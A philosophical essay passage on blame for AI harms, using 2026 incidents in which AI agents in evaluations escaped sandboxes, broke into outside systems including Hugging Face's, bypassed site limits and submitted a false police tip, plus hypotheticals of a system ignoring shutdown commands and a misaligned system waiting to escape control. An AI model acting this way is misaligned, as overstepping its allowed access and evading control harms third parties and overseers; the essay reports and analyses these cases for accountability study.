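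The restart on 7 July is the best evidence for blame. Staff had just seen an intruder compromise a service inside the testing environment, and ten days earlier their colleagues had caught agents misusing the same service. On 20 July OpenAI cut off all outside network access for workloads of this kind and moved them to stronger sandboxes. It could have taken these precautions two weeks earlier, though doing so would have delayed some research.

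In OpenAI's defence, its repairs of 5 and 6 July were genuine, and warnings look clearer afterwards. The company also says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating. This is a poor excuse for the company, since its own responders had found the agents' messages on 27 June. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

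These facts support a charge of negligence against OpenAI as an organisation. They do not establish recklessness, which would require that someone realised the agents might attack outsiders and let the tests continue without good enough reason. The on-call staff on 27 June may have realised this, or they may have thought the trouble would stay inside the company. Alexander and Ferzan would blame them only if they realised it. Zimmerman would blame them only if they also believed it was wrong to continue, and there is no evidence that they did.

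OpenAI's response was mostly creditable. It told the public on 21 July, stopped running and training the research model mainly responsible by 25 July, and asked the outside organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. But its first public account was thin, and Forlini contrasts it with Hugging Face's fuller one in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). The harm was small. The intruder reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

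### Claude's unintended actions and the false police tip

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the outside firm that ran the test environment knew it was open.

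In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Anthropic resembles Birch here because it did not know about the open connection but could have found out. It says that checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the records as they came in, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Finding out would also have been quick. Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified the first three incidents by the next day, using evidence that had been in its own files for months. This supports a finding of negligence, which Anthropic shares with its partner, but not of recklessness, because there is no sign that anyone suspected the connection was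 open.

Anthropic described its review as consistent with "a blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. Engineers use blameless reviews because people who fear punishment hide their mistakes. That is a good reason for a company not to punish an employee who reports an error, but it doesn't show that outsiders would be wrong to blame the company.

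Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents in October. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of behaviour: using a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on one of Claude's tools. Anthropic judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, where Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

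The case that drew the most attention took place on 18 July. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude submitted a form saying it might have information about a killing. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

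Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of harm without foreseeing a false murder tip in particular, because a model that acts on enough random pages of the live internet will eventually reach a form that matters to somebody. Anthropic could have used copies of the pages or blocked the model from submitting anything, and neither precaution sounds expensive. So this too looks like negligence, though minor. The tip did no damage because the site's spam filter stopped it, not because of any precaution Anthropic took. In Anthropic's favor, Claude sent the tip five days before Anthropic began its review and learned how its models had been behaving on the open internet.

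Anthropic told the agencies concerned, briefed the White House and began to change Claude's training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. After the July discoveries, it had already built a system that detects and blocks attempts by a model to escape a test, and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

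None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe, and they don't show how likely one is, but they do matter for blame. Until the summer of 2026, a company could say with some plausibility that it had not expected its agents to escape a sandbox and attack strangers. A company that now runs a stronger model behind similar barriers and ignores similar alerts could not say that. If people died as a result, its managers would resemble Alder's much more than Birch's.

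## Does blame depend on whether the catastrophe happens?

The July break-ins did little damage, and a spam filter caught the false murder tip. With worse luck, companies taking the same risks might have killed someone. To see whether luck should affect how much we blame them, imagine a developer called Aspen, whose managers saw the same alarming test result as Alder's and released the same system anyway. The defect appears only in extreme cold. Alder had a severe winter, and a million people died. Aspen had a mild winter and replaced the system in the spring, and nobody outside the company ever heard about the test. Most people would want Alder's managers to go to prison, but Aspen's managers would probably get a bonus, even though they made the same decision.

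### Moral luck and the lorry driver

Neither company controlled the weather. According to the Control Principle, we can judge people morally for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains that it follows that two people should not be judged differently if they differ only in things they could not control. Yet we seem to break this rule all the time. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "moral luck", expecting the phrase to sound like a contradiction.

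In *Moral Luck*, his reply to Williams, Nagel describes a driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he cannot stop in time, he will blame himself for the child's death, but if no child appears, he will blame himself only slightly, for the brakes, although his negligence is the same. Nagel thought that the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control and the practice of breaking it are both too deeply rooted to give up, so he regarded the conflict as a real paradox and not a mistake.

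Williams's own example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, explains that Williams expected even a sober, attentive driver travelling at a safe speed to feel something like self-reproach, which Williams called agent-regret. A bystander may be just as sorry that the child died, but only the driver thinks "I did this", and he may want to make amends. We would worry about a driver who shrugged and said it wasn't his fault.

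If Cedar's engineers took every reasonable care, they would be in the lorry driver's position. Susan Wolf thinks there is an unnamed virtue in taking responsibility for the results of one's actions even when one is not to blame for them. Like generosity, it involves giving more than justice requires. It would give Cedar a reason that doesn't depend on fault to help the victims' families. But agent-regret looks much like guilt from the outside, and a reckless company could exploit this by expressing sorrow when it ought to admit fault.

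### Are Alder and Aspen equally to blame?

Many philosophers think the two sets of managers are equally blameworthy, and they explain our different reactions consistently with the Control Principle. One explanation is that we rarely know what people were thinking, so we use results as evidence. A disaster suggests that somebody ignored a warning, but without one, nobody has a reason to open Aspen's files. If we knew that both sets of managers had read the same test result and released the system for the same reasons, we should stop treating them differently.

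Michael Zimmerman distinguishes the scope of responsibility from its degree. Alder's managers are responsible for more than Aspen's, a million deaths rather than none, but they are not more blameworthy. A bereaved family can therefore truthfully say that Alder killed their daughter, which nobody could say of Aspen, without implying that Aspen's managers behaved any better.

Other philosophers hold that results do matter. Hartman's *In Defense of Moral Luck* argues that luck in how things turn out can partly determine how blameworthy a person is. Michael Moore asks those who seek a compromise why the rest of us should not also blame the unlucky driver more than the lucky one, if the unlucky driver is right to blame himself more.

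Nagel observed that the blame we assign for negligence seems to correspond to the fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This is a plausible description of our habits, but it would give absurd results as a rule for AI developers. An engineer whose momentary lapse led to a million deaths would be far more to blame than a murderer with one victim. Aspen's managers, whose gamble harmed nobody, would deserve no blame, though even Nagel's negligent driver who hits nobody has to blame himself a little.

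Zimmerman's view has awkward consequences too, because the choices people face also depend on luck. Suppose a banker would have released the system just as Alder's managers did, but nobody ever offered him a job in AI. Zimmerman concludes that the banker is as blameworthy as they are, although there is nothing he is to blame *for*. Few people will accept that. We can reject it and still hold Alder and Aspen equally blameworthy, since Aspen's managers actually made the decision. Philosophers have found it hard to justify distinguishing people who made such a decision from people who would have made it, but the alternatives seem worse.

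### How much outcomes affect people's judgements

If everyone found it obvious that Alder deserves more blame, that would be some evidence that results matter. Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, tested this with two versions of a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version the mother, Anna, returns to find that her son has drowned, and in the other the mother, Beth, finds hers standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 Americans each read one version, and in another, 95 read both. All rated the mother's conduct on seven-point scales.

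The effect sizes in the table measure the gap between the two mothers' average ratings relative to how much the ratings varied. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Judgement | Effect when people read one story | Effect when people read both | Share of those reading both who rated the mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong it was | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| How blameworthy she was | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
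| How impermissible it was | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| How much punishment she deserved | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

When people could compare the two cases, the great majority blamed the mothers equally, but more than a third gave them different amounts of punishment.

Kneer and Machery's second story is closer to Birch's case. A toymaker buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead, and uses it without having it tested. In one version three children die, and in the other the paint is harmless. Of the 320 people who read both versions, 83% blamed the toymaker equally in each. But the outcome's average effect on blame was almost as large as among people who read only one version (0.30 against 0.33), so a minority must have distinguished sharply between the two versions.

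A further experiment with the bath story, involving 566 people, suggests why the outcome matters so much to people who see only one. Readers of Beth's story put the probability of an accident at 47% on average, while readers of Anna's put it at 59%. They thought Anna should have known more about the danger than Beth, though not that she actually had. The reason was hindsight bias, as the drowning had made the danger look more obvious than it was.

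One weakness of the experiments is that people who read both bath stories always read about the drowning first, and order can affect such judgments. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes a study in which moral philosophers were as prone to order effects as everyone else. However, when Kneer and Machery asked 121 other people about the principle without a story, about three-quarters still agreed that two people who differ only in luck are equally blameworthy. That does not prove the principle true, but defenders of moral luck can hardly claim that common sense is plainly on their side.

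The public will see only one outcome, like the people who read only one story. After a catastrophe, they will probably exaggerate how obvious the danger was to the developer, and after a lucky escape they will probably underrate it. A disaster may be good evidence that a system was dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that its makers could have known. An investigator can correct for hindsight by finding out what the company's staff wrote about the risk before the release.

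### Nobody left to blame anyone

If a catastrophe kills a million people, the survivors can hold a trial, but human extinction would leave no courts, no families to compensate, and nobody even to feel agent-regret. People can therefore only hold a developer to account for risking extinction if it has not caused extinction. If blame depends on results, such developers deserve only the mild blame we give to the lucky, while a developer that did cause extinction would deserve the most blame and never receive it. So even someone who believes in moral luck has a practical reason to hold developers to account for the risks they take, without waiting for the result.

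Laws that apply only after harm has happened cannot do this. Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable if those systems cause a catastrophe. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a new criminal offence for companies whose AI does serious harm, unless they can prove they took reasonable precautions. Either law could reach Alder, but neither would reach Aspen. (A proposal discussed in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) would narrow the gap by letting people sue over disasters that were nearly catastrophic.)

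### A crime of endangering humanity

In *Endangering Humanity*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon (2017) proposes an international crime that someone could commit even if no catastrophe follows. She calls it postericide and defines it as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Humanity is nearly extinct, in her sense, when some process is under way that would wipe us out if it continued. This would be true if eight billion people were all about to die, but not if only a few thousand were left and their descendants were secure. Anyone who starts such a process, or makes an existing one worse, could be guilty even if somebody else stops it in time. Aspen's gamble would be postericide if it had risked everyone's life rather than a million lives.

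McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. Prosecutors do not have to show that a particular drunk driver nearly hit someone, only that he did the kind of thing that kills people. Many countries have endangerment offences like this, but international criminal law has none, and McKinnon says all its existing crimes require intention. Postericide would add both endangerment and recklessness to international criminal law. It would also allow an international court to act when a government permitted or created the danger.

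National endangerment laws may not help much against a danger that has never killed anyone. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a blog post whose author is not a lawyer, argues that American law mostly aims to stop people from repeating what has already killed someone, and is seldom based on speculation about what might. Laws that work this way would come too late for extinction, because it can happen only once.

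McKinnon bases the crime on the loss of human security, meaning dependable access to safety and other basic goods, that people would suffer while humanity was close to extinction. Because this basis does not rely on the loss of all future generations, it avoids a dispute about whether being extinct is bad. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Almost everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it involved suffering and early death, but philosophers disagree about whether the state that follows is bad at all.

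Postericide does not cover negligence, so a company that carelessly missed the danger would not be guilty. A rival proposal, *omnicide*, is narrower still. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* defines it as the intentional destruction of humanity, which would exclude every developer who hopes that AI will turn out well. McKinnon's inclusion of recklessness is therefore important, but she describes reckless people as *conscious* that the danger they impose is impermissible. Taken literally, this would acquit a chief executive who sincerely believed that AI's benefits justified a 10% risk of extinction. Alexander and Ferzan's test would work better here, because it does not depend on his own judgment of his reasons.

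The offence is also vague. Legislators can set a limit for alcohol in the blood because they have counted the crashes, but there are no figures for extinctions. McKinnon replies that we can often tell that conduct makes an outcome more likely without knowing by how much. She borrows three conditions from the philosopher Henry Shue, under which we should act without a precise probability:

- the possible loss is massive;
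- the loss is likely enough to take seriously, because we understand well how it would come about and the conditions for it are building up;
- the cost of prevention is not excessive.

Climate change fits these conditions better than AI does. McKinnon lists AI among the dangers for which we have much less evidence and reliable theory, so a defendant could argue that nobody understands well enough how AI would cause extinction. A prosecutor might cite laboratory tests in which models have resisted shutdown, but a court would need far more evidence to convict.

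Proving a guilty mind would be hard as well. Just Security points out that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers wherever the law requires proof that they acted knowingly or wilfully. The best evidence would be a company's own tests and internal messages, which creates a problem for deterrence. McKinnon concedes that the people responsible, many of them rich and powerful, might try hard to hide what they were doing and so make the danger worse. A company that feared prosecution might also stop running the tests that reveal danger.

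McKinnon also worries that a new crime could weaken international criminal law, which is already fragile. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI developers, have not joined the International Criminal Court. A contributor to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question* argued that adding ecocide, a proposed crime of destroying the environment, without wider reforms would leave courts unable to prosecute the companies mainly responsible. The same would be true of postericide, since international courts try only individuals.

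These objections apply more to McKinnon's court than to her principle. A national law could punish specific acts, such as releasing a powerful model without required tests or concealing a bad result. Like a blood-alcohol limit, it would let people know in advance what they must not do.

### What do harmless releases show?

Developers who have released many models without a catastrophe may feel that events have vindicated them. Williams thought events could vindicate a decision. His example, which Dan-Cohen discusses in *Luck and Identity* (2007), is the painter Gauguin, who deserts his family to pursue his art. In Williams's view, only success could redeem the decision, and success depended partly on luck. Gauguin could not really regret having left if he became a great painter, but he would if he failed.

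If an AI company's gamble led to a cure for cancer, its founders might be unable to regret it. But people whose lives they had risked without asking could still complain of how they were treated, just as the family Gauguin abandoned could. Nagel thought that success sometimes justifies a gamble, but not when the act is so risky that no result could make it right. Humanity survived the 1945 Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, but that alone does not show that the scientists were entitled to run it.

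Safe releases are some evidence about the size of the risk. If each release carried a 20% chance of catastrophe, ten safe ones in a row would happen only about 11% of the time, so such a run is evidence against a risk that high. It is little evidence against a risk of 2% per release, because ten safe releases in a row would then be unsurprising. Developers would need 149 safe releases in a row to show with 95% confidence that the risk was below 2%, and about three million to show that it was below one in a million. These figures assume that later models are no more dangerous than earlier ones.

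Extinction adds a further difficulty, because anyone alive to check the record of past releases will find that none of them killed everyone, however large the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence that the risk was low.

A good track record may also be weaker evidence of safety for AI than for bridges or aircraft. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a misaligned system that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape their control. Until then, its record would look the same as a safe system's.

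A good record can give a company a reason to release another similar model, but it can't justify the risks the company took before it had that record. Aspen's managers had a test result that showed they should not release, and a mild winter did not make that result wrong. Near misses are more informative than uneventful releases. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents could get through barriers their makers had trusted, which no number of uneventful releases would have shown.

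## Who is responsible when many people contributed?

Alder's managers had all seen the same alarming test result when they released their system. In a real company, the people who approve a release have often seen different evidence, and many others inside and outside the company have contributed to the release.

### One release and ten contributors

Another hypothetical developer, Hazel, sells an AI system for running electricity grids. Its testers, safety staff and product team must each approve the system before release, and all three do. The system later starts cutting off power and ignores commands to shut down, and a million people die.

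| Contributor | What they did |
|---|---|
| Researchers | Noted in a log that the system had twice ignored a shutdown command in simulation |
| Testers | Had two weeks instead of six, and reported no failures in the tests they completed |
| Safety staff | Never saw the log, and approved the release on condition that operators could disconnect the system by hand |
| Product team | Left it to customers to install the manual switch, and approved the release |
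| Chief executive | Signed after reading a one-page summary that left out the condition |
| Board | Set the launch date and never asked about testing |
| Investors | Pressed for an early launch |
| Customers (the electricity companies) | Put off installing the switch until spring |
| Users (the control-room operators) | Saw odd behaviour in December and did not report it |
| Government | Had no rule requiring an outside check |

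Together, these people knew enough to prevent the disaster, but nobody knew all of it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials shape a policy that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person contributed, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them. He rejected the common tendency to blame either whoever is in charge or everyone equally. At Hazel, blaming whoever is in charge would make the chief executive answer for a log she never saw, and blaming everyone equally would hold a control-room operator as responsible as the board.

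Griffin, Green and Welie (2025) apply Thompson's problem to AI developers in *Excuses, excuses*. They found four common excuses, which Devdiscourse's *'Problem of many hands' shields AI developers from blame* summarises: the developers did not intend the harmful use, could not have predicted it, had to follow orders, or were part of a process that always does some harm. Hazel's testers could say they had to follow orders, since they did not choose to lose four weeks. But they could still have written at the top of their report that they had run only a third of the tests.

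In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which philosophers call the responsibility gap. A machine that learns may behave in ways its makers could neither predict nor control, so they seem to lack the knowledge and control that blame requires. The gap could arise even if only one person had built the machine. Cedar, whose engineers ran every known test, comes close to a real gap, but Hazel does not, because its researchers had seen the fault.

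Matthias feared that such gaps threaten "the moral framework of society". Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that the gaps exist but denies that they are new or especially worrying. Blame is supposed to deter wrongdoing and teach people to notice moral reasons, and Gogoshin thinks we can pursue those aims without deciding who deserves to suffer. Gogoshin also holds that the people and agendas behind AI matter more than how hard the machines are to understand. Gogoshin is partly right, since repairing Hazel's approval process would protect more people than identifying exactly who was to blame. But executives are more likely to repair it if they expect to answer for its failures.

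### Blaming the company

Most people would blame Hazel. Many philosophers agree that a company can deserve blame in its own right, because it has aims and a settled way of making decisions. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit support this view with a puzzle about voting. Suppose Hazel had used a release committee with one member from each of the three teams, and a release is safe only if the testing was adequate and operators will have the switch.

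| | Was the testing adequate? | Will operators have the switch? | Is the release safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester | No | Yes | No |
| Safety officer | Yes | No | No |
| Product manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members think the release is unsafe, but it goes ahead if Hazel's rule is to release a system whenever a majority is satisfied on each condition. The decision is then Hazel's, although most members disagree with it, and blaming them individually would overlook the flaw in the rule.

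One objection to blaming a company is that it cannot feel remorse, and a fine falls on shareholders and staff who may have done nothing wrong. Some philosophers also doubt that companies choose freely enough to deserve blame, since people designed how they make decisions. Directors might welcome blame for the company if it drew attention away from them.

In the original case, the company, Hazel, deserves blame for a procedure that let a safety condition get lost between two teams. Hazel can change that procedure, which no single tester could do. But particular people designed or tolerated it, so even after blaming the company, we should still ask which individuals may be responsible.

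### Does blame come in shares?

One way to blame individuals is to divide responsibility according to how much each contributed. The philosopher Sara Bernstein defends a principle of this kind. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks her argument for it confuses causing part of an outcome with partly causing an outcome. If two assassins' bullets are both needed to kill a man, each assassin partly caused the whole death rather than causing half of it.

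Michael Zimmerman argues that several people can each be fully responsible for the same harm, because the presence of other wrongdoers is no excuse. He rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people contribute. If it did, Hazel could halve each employee's blame by doubling its staff. Even then, a thousand people who equally divided responsibility for a million deaths would each be responsible for a thousand.

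Bernstein's principle also gives different answers under different theories of causation. In Hazel's case all three teams had to approve, so each could have stopped the release by refusing. If any one team's approval had been enough and all three had approved, no single refusal would have changed anything. On the theory that causing a harm means making a difference to whether it happens, the teams are less responsible in this second case. On a rival theory, causing something means transferring energy to it. This theory fits shootings better than approvals, and it makes each contributor more responsible when their act was enough by itself.

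The first theory awkwardly implies that a company could weaken every team's responsibility by removing the teams' vetoes and collecting more signatures than the company needed. Kiener avoids this by following Zimmerman, so that each team that approved remains responsible whatever the others did. He makes an exception for people who stood ready to act but never did. If Hazel had kept a second safety team in reserve to approve whatever the first refused, that team might deserve blame for agreeing to the arrangement, but not for the deaths.

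Investors and other outsiders are more naturally accused of complicity, which means contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz holds each of the airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945 accountable. So many planes took part that no single airman made a noticeable difference, but each intentionally joined a common project of destruction. Hazel's contributors also had a common project, but it was to launch a product, so the investors' complicity depends largely on what they knew. They share in the wrong if they understood that an early launch would cut the testing, but they have a much better excuse if they believed that Hazel would keep to its tests and work faster.

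### Duties that come with a job

Shares of blame give people little guidance before anything goes wrong. A list of duties for each job gives more, and Kiener provides one for self-driving cars. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must include unusual conditions, and interface designers must show clearly what the system is doing. Users must stay alert and keep within the system's limits. Executives must not let commercial goals override safety.

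By this standard, Hazel's researchers should have sent their log to the testers, the testers should have admitted how little they had tested, and the operators should have reported what they saw in December. The safety staff are harder to judge because they set the right condition. They might say that enforcing it was the product team's job, and the product team might say it was the customers' job.

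If nobody had the job of checking that the switch was in place, then under a theory based only on job descriptions, no one would be at fault for its absence. But Hazel's chief executive was responsible for assigning jobs, under the board's supervision, so the missing check counts against them more than against the staff below. The board's choice of launch date also matters, because it took away the time in which someone might have noticed.

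### Too much responsibility, not too little

Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than a gap. He relies on what he calls strict moral answerability, which does not require fault. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who kills a child through no fault of his own. The child's parents may ask the driver to explain what happened, and he would insult them by saying that it had nothing to do with him. Kiener supports this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, that a reason still applies after we fail to satisfy it. Someone who misses a promised trip to the beach with the children should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone, and now that he has hit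 someone, the next best thing is to answer for it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what we expect of the driver, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker disagrees, because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was sound.

At Hazel almost everyone would be answerable, down to the operators. The government is harder to include, because Kiener's condition concerns people who cause a harm, and the government only failed to prevent one. Someone who made a small contribution is still answerable, though their obligation to explain themselves may be weaker. Even Cedar's blameless engineers would owe the victims' families an explanation.

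Kiener points out that this creates a dilemma. Investigators cannot question everyone who worked on a large AI system, but picking out a few people seems arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that someone can step forward and take responsibility, which gives others permission to hold them to it. Hazel's chief executive could do this. The dilemma also looks less severe than he suggests, because investigators can start with the people who could have stopped the release and then follow the records to everyone else, which isn't arbitrary.

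A bereaved family might get ten honest explanations from Hazel and still want to know whom to blame. Kiener replies that it is unclear why we would also need blame once people have properly answered for themselves, but he accepts that their answers may reveal faults that deserve it. It is sensible for an inquiry to seek explanations before considering blame. But if the answers showed that the board had known about the log, an explanation would not be enough.

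### What individual employees owe

Suppose one of Hazel's testers believes that two weeks of testing is dangerously short. She could object, refuse to sign, warn people outside the company, or resign. Objecting requires the least sacrifice, and it may be enough if her managers haven't thought about the problem. She must also refuse to sign a report she believes is misleading, because other people will take her signature to mean that they can stop worrying.

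Warning outsiders is harder for an employee to justify, since she owes her employer some loyalty and might be wrong. The philosopher Richard De George argued that she *may* go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her manager, and she has tried the company's other channels. In his view, she *must* do so only if she also has evidence that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think that speaking out will work.

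These conditions fit a car with faulty brakes better than they fit advanced AI. If the launch is on Friday, the tester has no time to try every internal channel. She may also have no proof, because nobody knows how to measure the risk. Demanding convincing evidence would then excuse silence in the cases with the most at stake. It seems more reasonable to require less proof from her when the possible harm is greater, and to let her start with a regulator or an independent expert instead of a journalist, so that a mistaken warning does less damage.

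In 2024, current and former staff of leading AI companies asked for something similar in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and a promise that companies would not retaliate against people who went public after other methods had failed. Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the staff did not involve breaking the law. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). But the committee included many of the company's directors, so it would be less useful to someone with a complaint about the board.

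Resigning ends an employee's own part in the project and can draw attention to a danger, but it also leaves the company with one less cautious person. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that he thought the company was "fairly close" to AI as capable as people but not ready for the consequences. He suspected that other departing colleagues felt the same, and described a "chilling effect" on those who wanted to publish research about the risks. His account is some evidence that objecting from inside had stopped working for him, though he could not speak for everyone else who left.

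How much we can ask of employees depends partly on what they would lose by speaking up or leaving. A wealthy senior researcher can give up her job more easily than a new graduate whose visa depends on it. Griffin and colleagues found that AI developers feel responsible for more than their assigned tasks, but often work in places that make it hard to act on conscience and lack a community that could examine their choices. The companies created many of those difficulties, so they can hardly blame staff for staying silent.

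### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had parted with three employees who it said had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). They were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Huo's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they gave their own account in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI, and that they say the company punished them for being outspoken.

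Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his belief that all three lost their jobs for putting safety before OpenAI's near-term interests.

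OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies, and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not disclose what information the researchers had shared.

Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule to make AI safer. OpenAI has good reasons for such rules, since a description of a weakness in its sandbox could help an attacker. But an outside evaluator can't do its work if staff may tell it only what the company wants it to hear. To judge the dismissals fairly, we would need to know what the three disclosed, whether METR or the other companies needed it, and whether the three had an approved way to share it. None of this is public, so we can't conclude from this case that OpenAI punished dissent or that the researchers behaved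 badly.

The dismissals may discourage other employees, whichever account is right. The three said they feared this had already happened. A tester who doesn't know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal has a strong reason to avoid talking to evaluators at all. OpenAI could reduce that fear without revealing secrets by publishing a rule about what its staff may tell outside investigators.

OpenAI has been in a similar dispute before. In *OpenAI #8*, a post by thezvi, the former employee Leopold Aschenbrenner describes receiving an official warning for sharing with the board a memo about weak security. He says that OpenAI questioned him about his colleagues' loyalty before dismissing him. This is also only one side of the story, but sharing a memo with the board is clearly an internal way to raise a warning.

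### Who has the main duty, according to experts?

The largest survey of expert opinion on the question is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their minds. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. 214 people completed all three. The study covered 24 types of risk, and the experts mostly rated only those in their own fields.

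The experts also rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings for most risks. Members of the public who might suffer the harm got only 2 or 3, although the experts judged them among the most vulnerable. Companies that supply computing power and data also got comparatively low ratings.

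The experts' estimates make this division of duties look urgent. On average, they estimated that if companies and governments carried on as they were, there was a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI with dangerous capabilities, and a 21% chance of one from AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective precautions, both estimates fell to 12%. The estimate for AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend fell from about 17% to 9%.

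These probabilities are shaky, and the study also defines catastrophe broadly enough to include purely financial losses. Some experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The risks overlap, so adding the percentages together would be a mistake.

The responsibility ratings have different limits. Each score combined how far an actor should lead, how far it could help, and how far it contributes to the harm. A developer might score highly because it has the most skill, even if an expert thought others had a stronger obligation. The study also treated a developer as a single actor, so its ratings can't show how to divide duties between Hazel's board and its testers. The experts rated who should deal with risks in advance, not whom to blame afterwards.

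Still, the result supports the reasonable principle that those who create a danger and can reduce it should not leave the work to those who can only suffer it. According to the study, a duty shared by many may disappear into an "accountability sink" where nobody feels bound by it. Competition makes this more likely, because a developer that slows down bears the disadvantage itself while everyone else gets most of the benefit.

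### Whom does the public blame?

Ordinary people often blame the AI itself. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told 50 people a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money and the system decides by itself to hack into bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. Later experiments changed the story, with different participants each time.

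| Story | Average blame for the AI | Average blame for the person |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for money, and the AI chooses to hack | 78 | 45 |
| A user orders the AI to hack | 47 | 87 |
| An AI asks a person for money, and the person chooses to hack | 26 | 94 |
| As in the first story, but with the AI described as two parts | 70 for the language model, 79 for the tool that acts | 28 |

People blamed whoever chose the crime, but they blamed a human who chose it (94) more than an AI that chose it (78), perhaps because they see an AI as less free.

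Another experiment, with 159 people, added the company that built the AI. In one version, the company found in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors, much as Alder did. In the other, it skipped the security tests, as Birch did. The company's average blame was 78 in the first version and not significantly different in the second. This is only weak evidence that people regard recklessness and negligence as equally bad, because nobody read both versions and the user was a criminal in only one of them.

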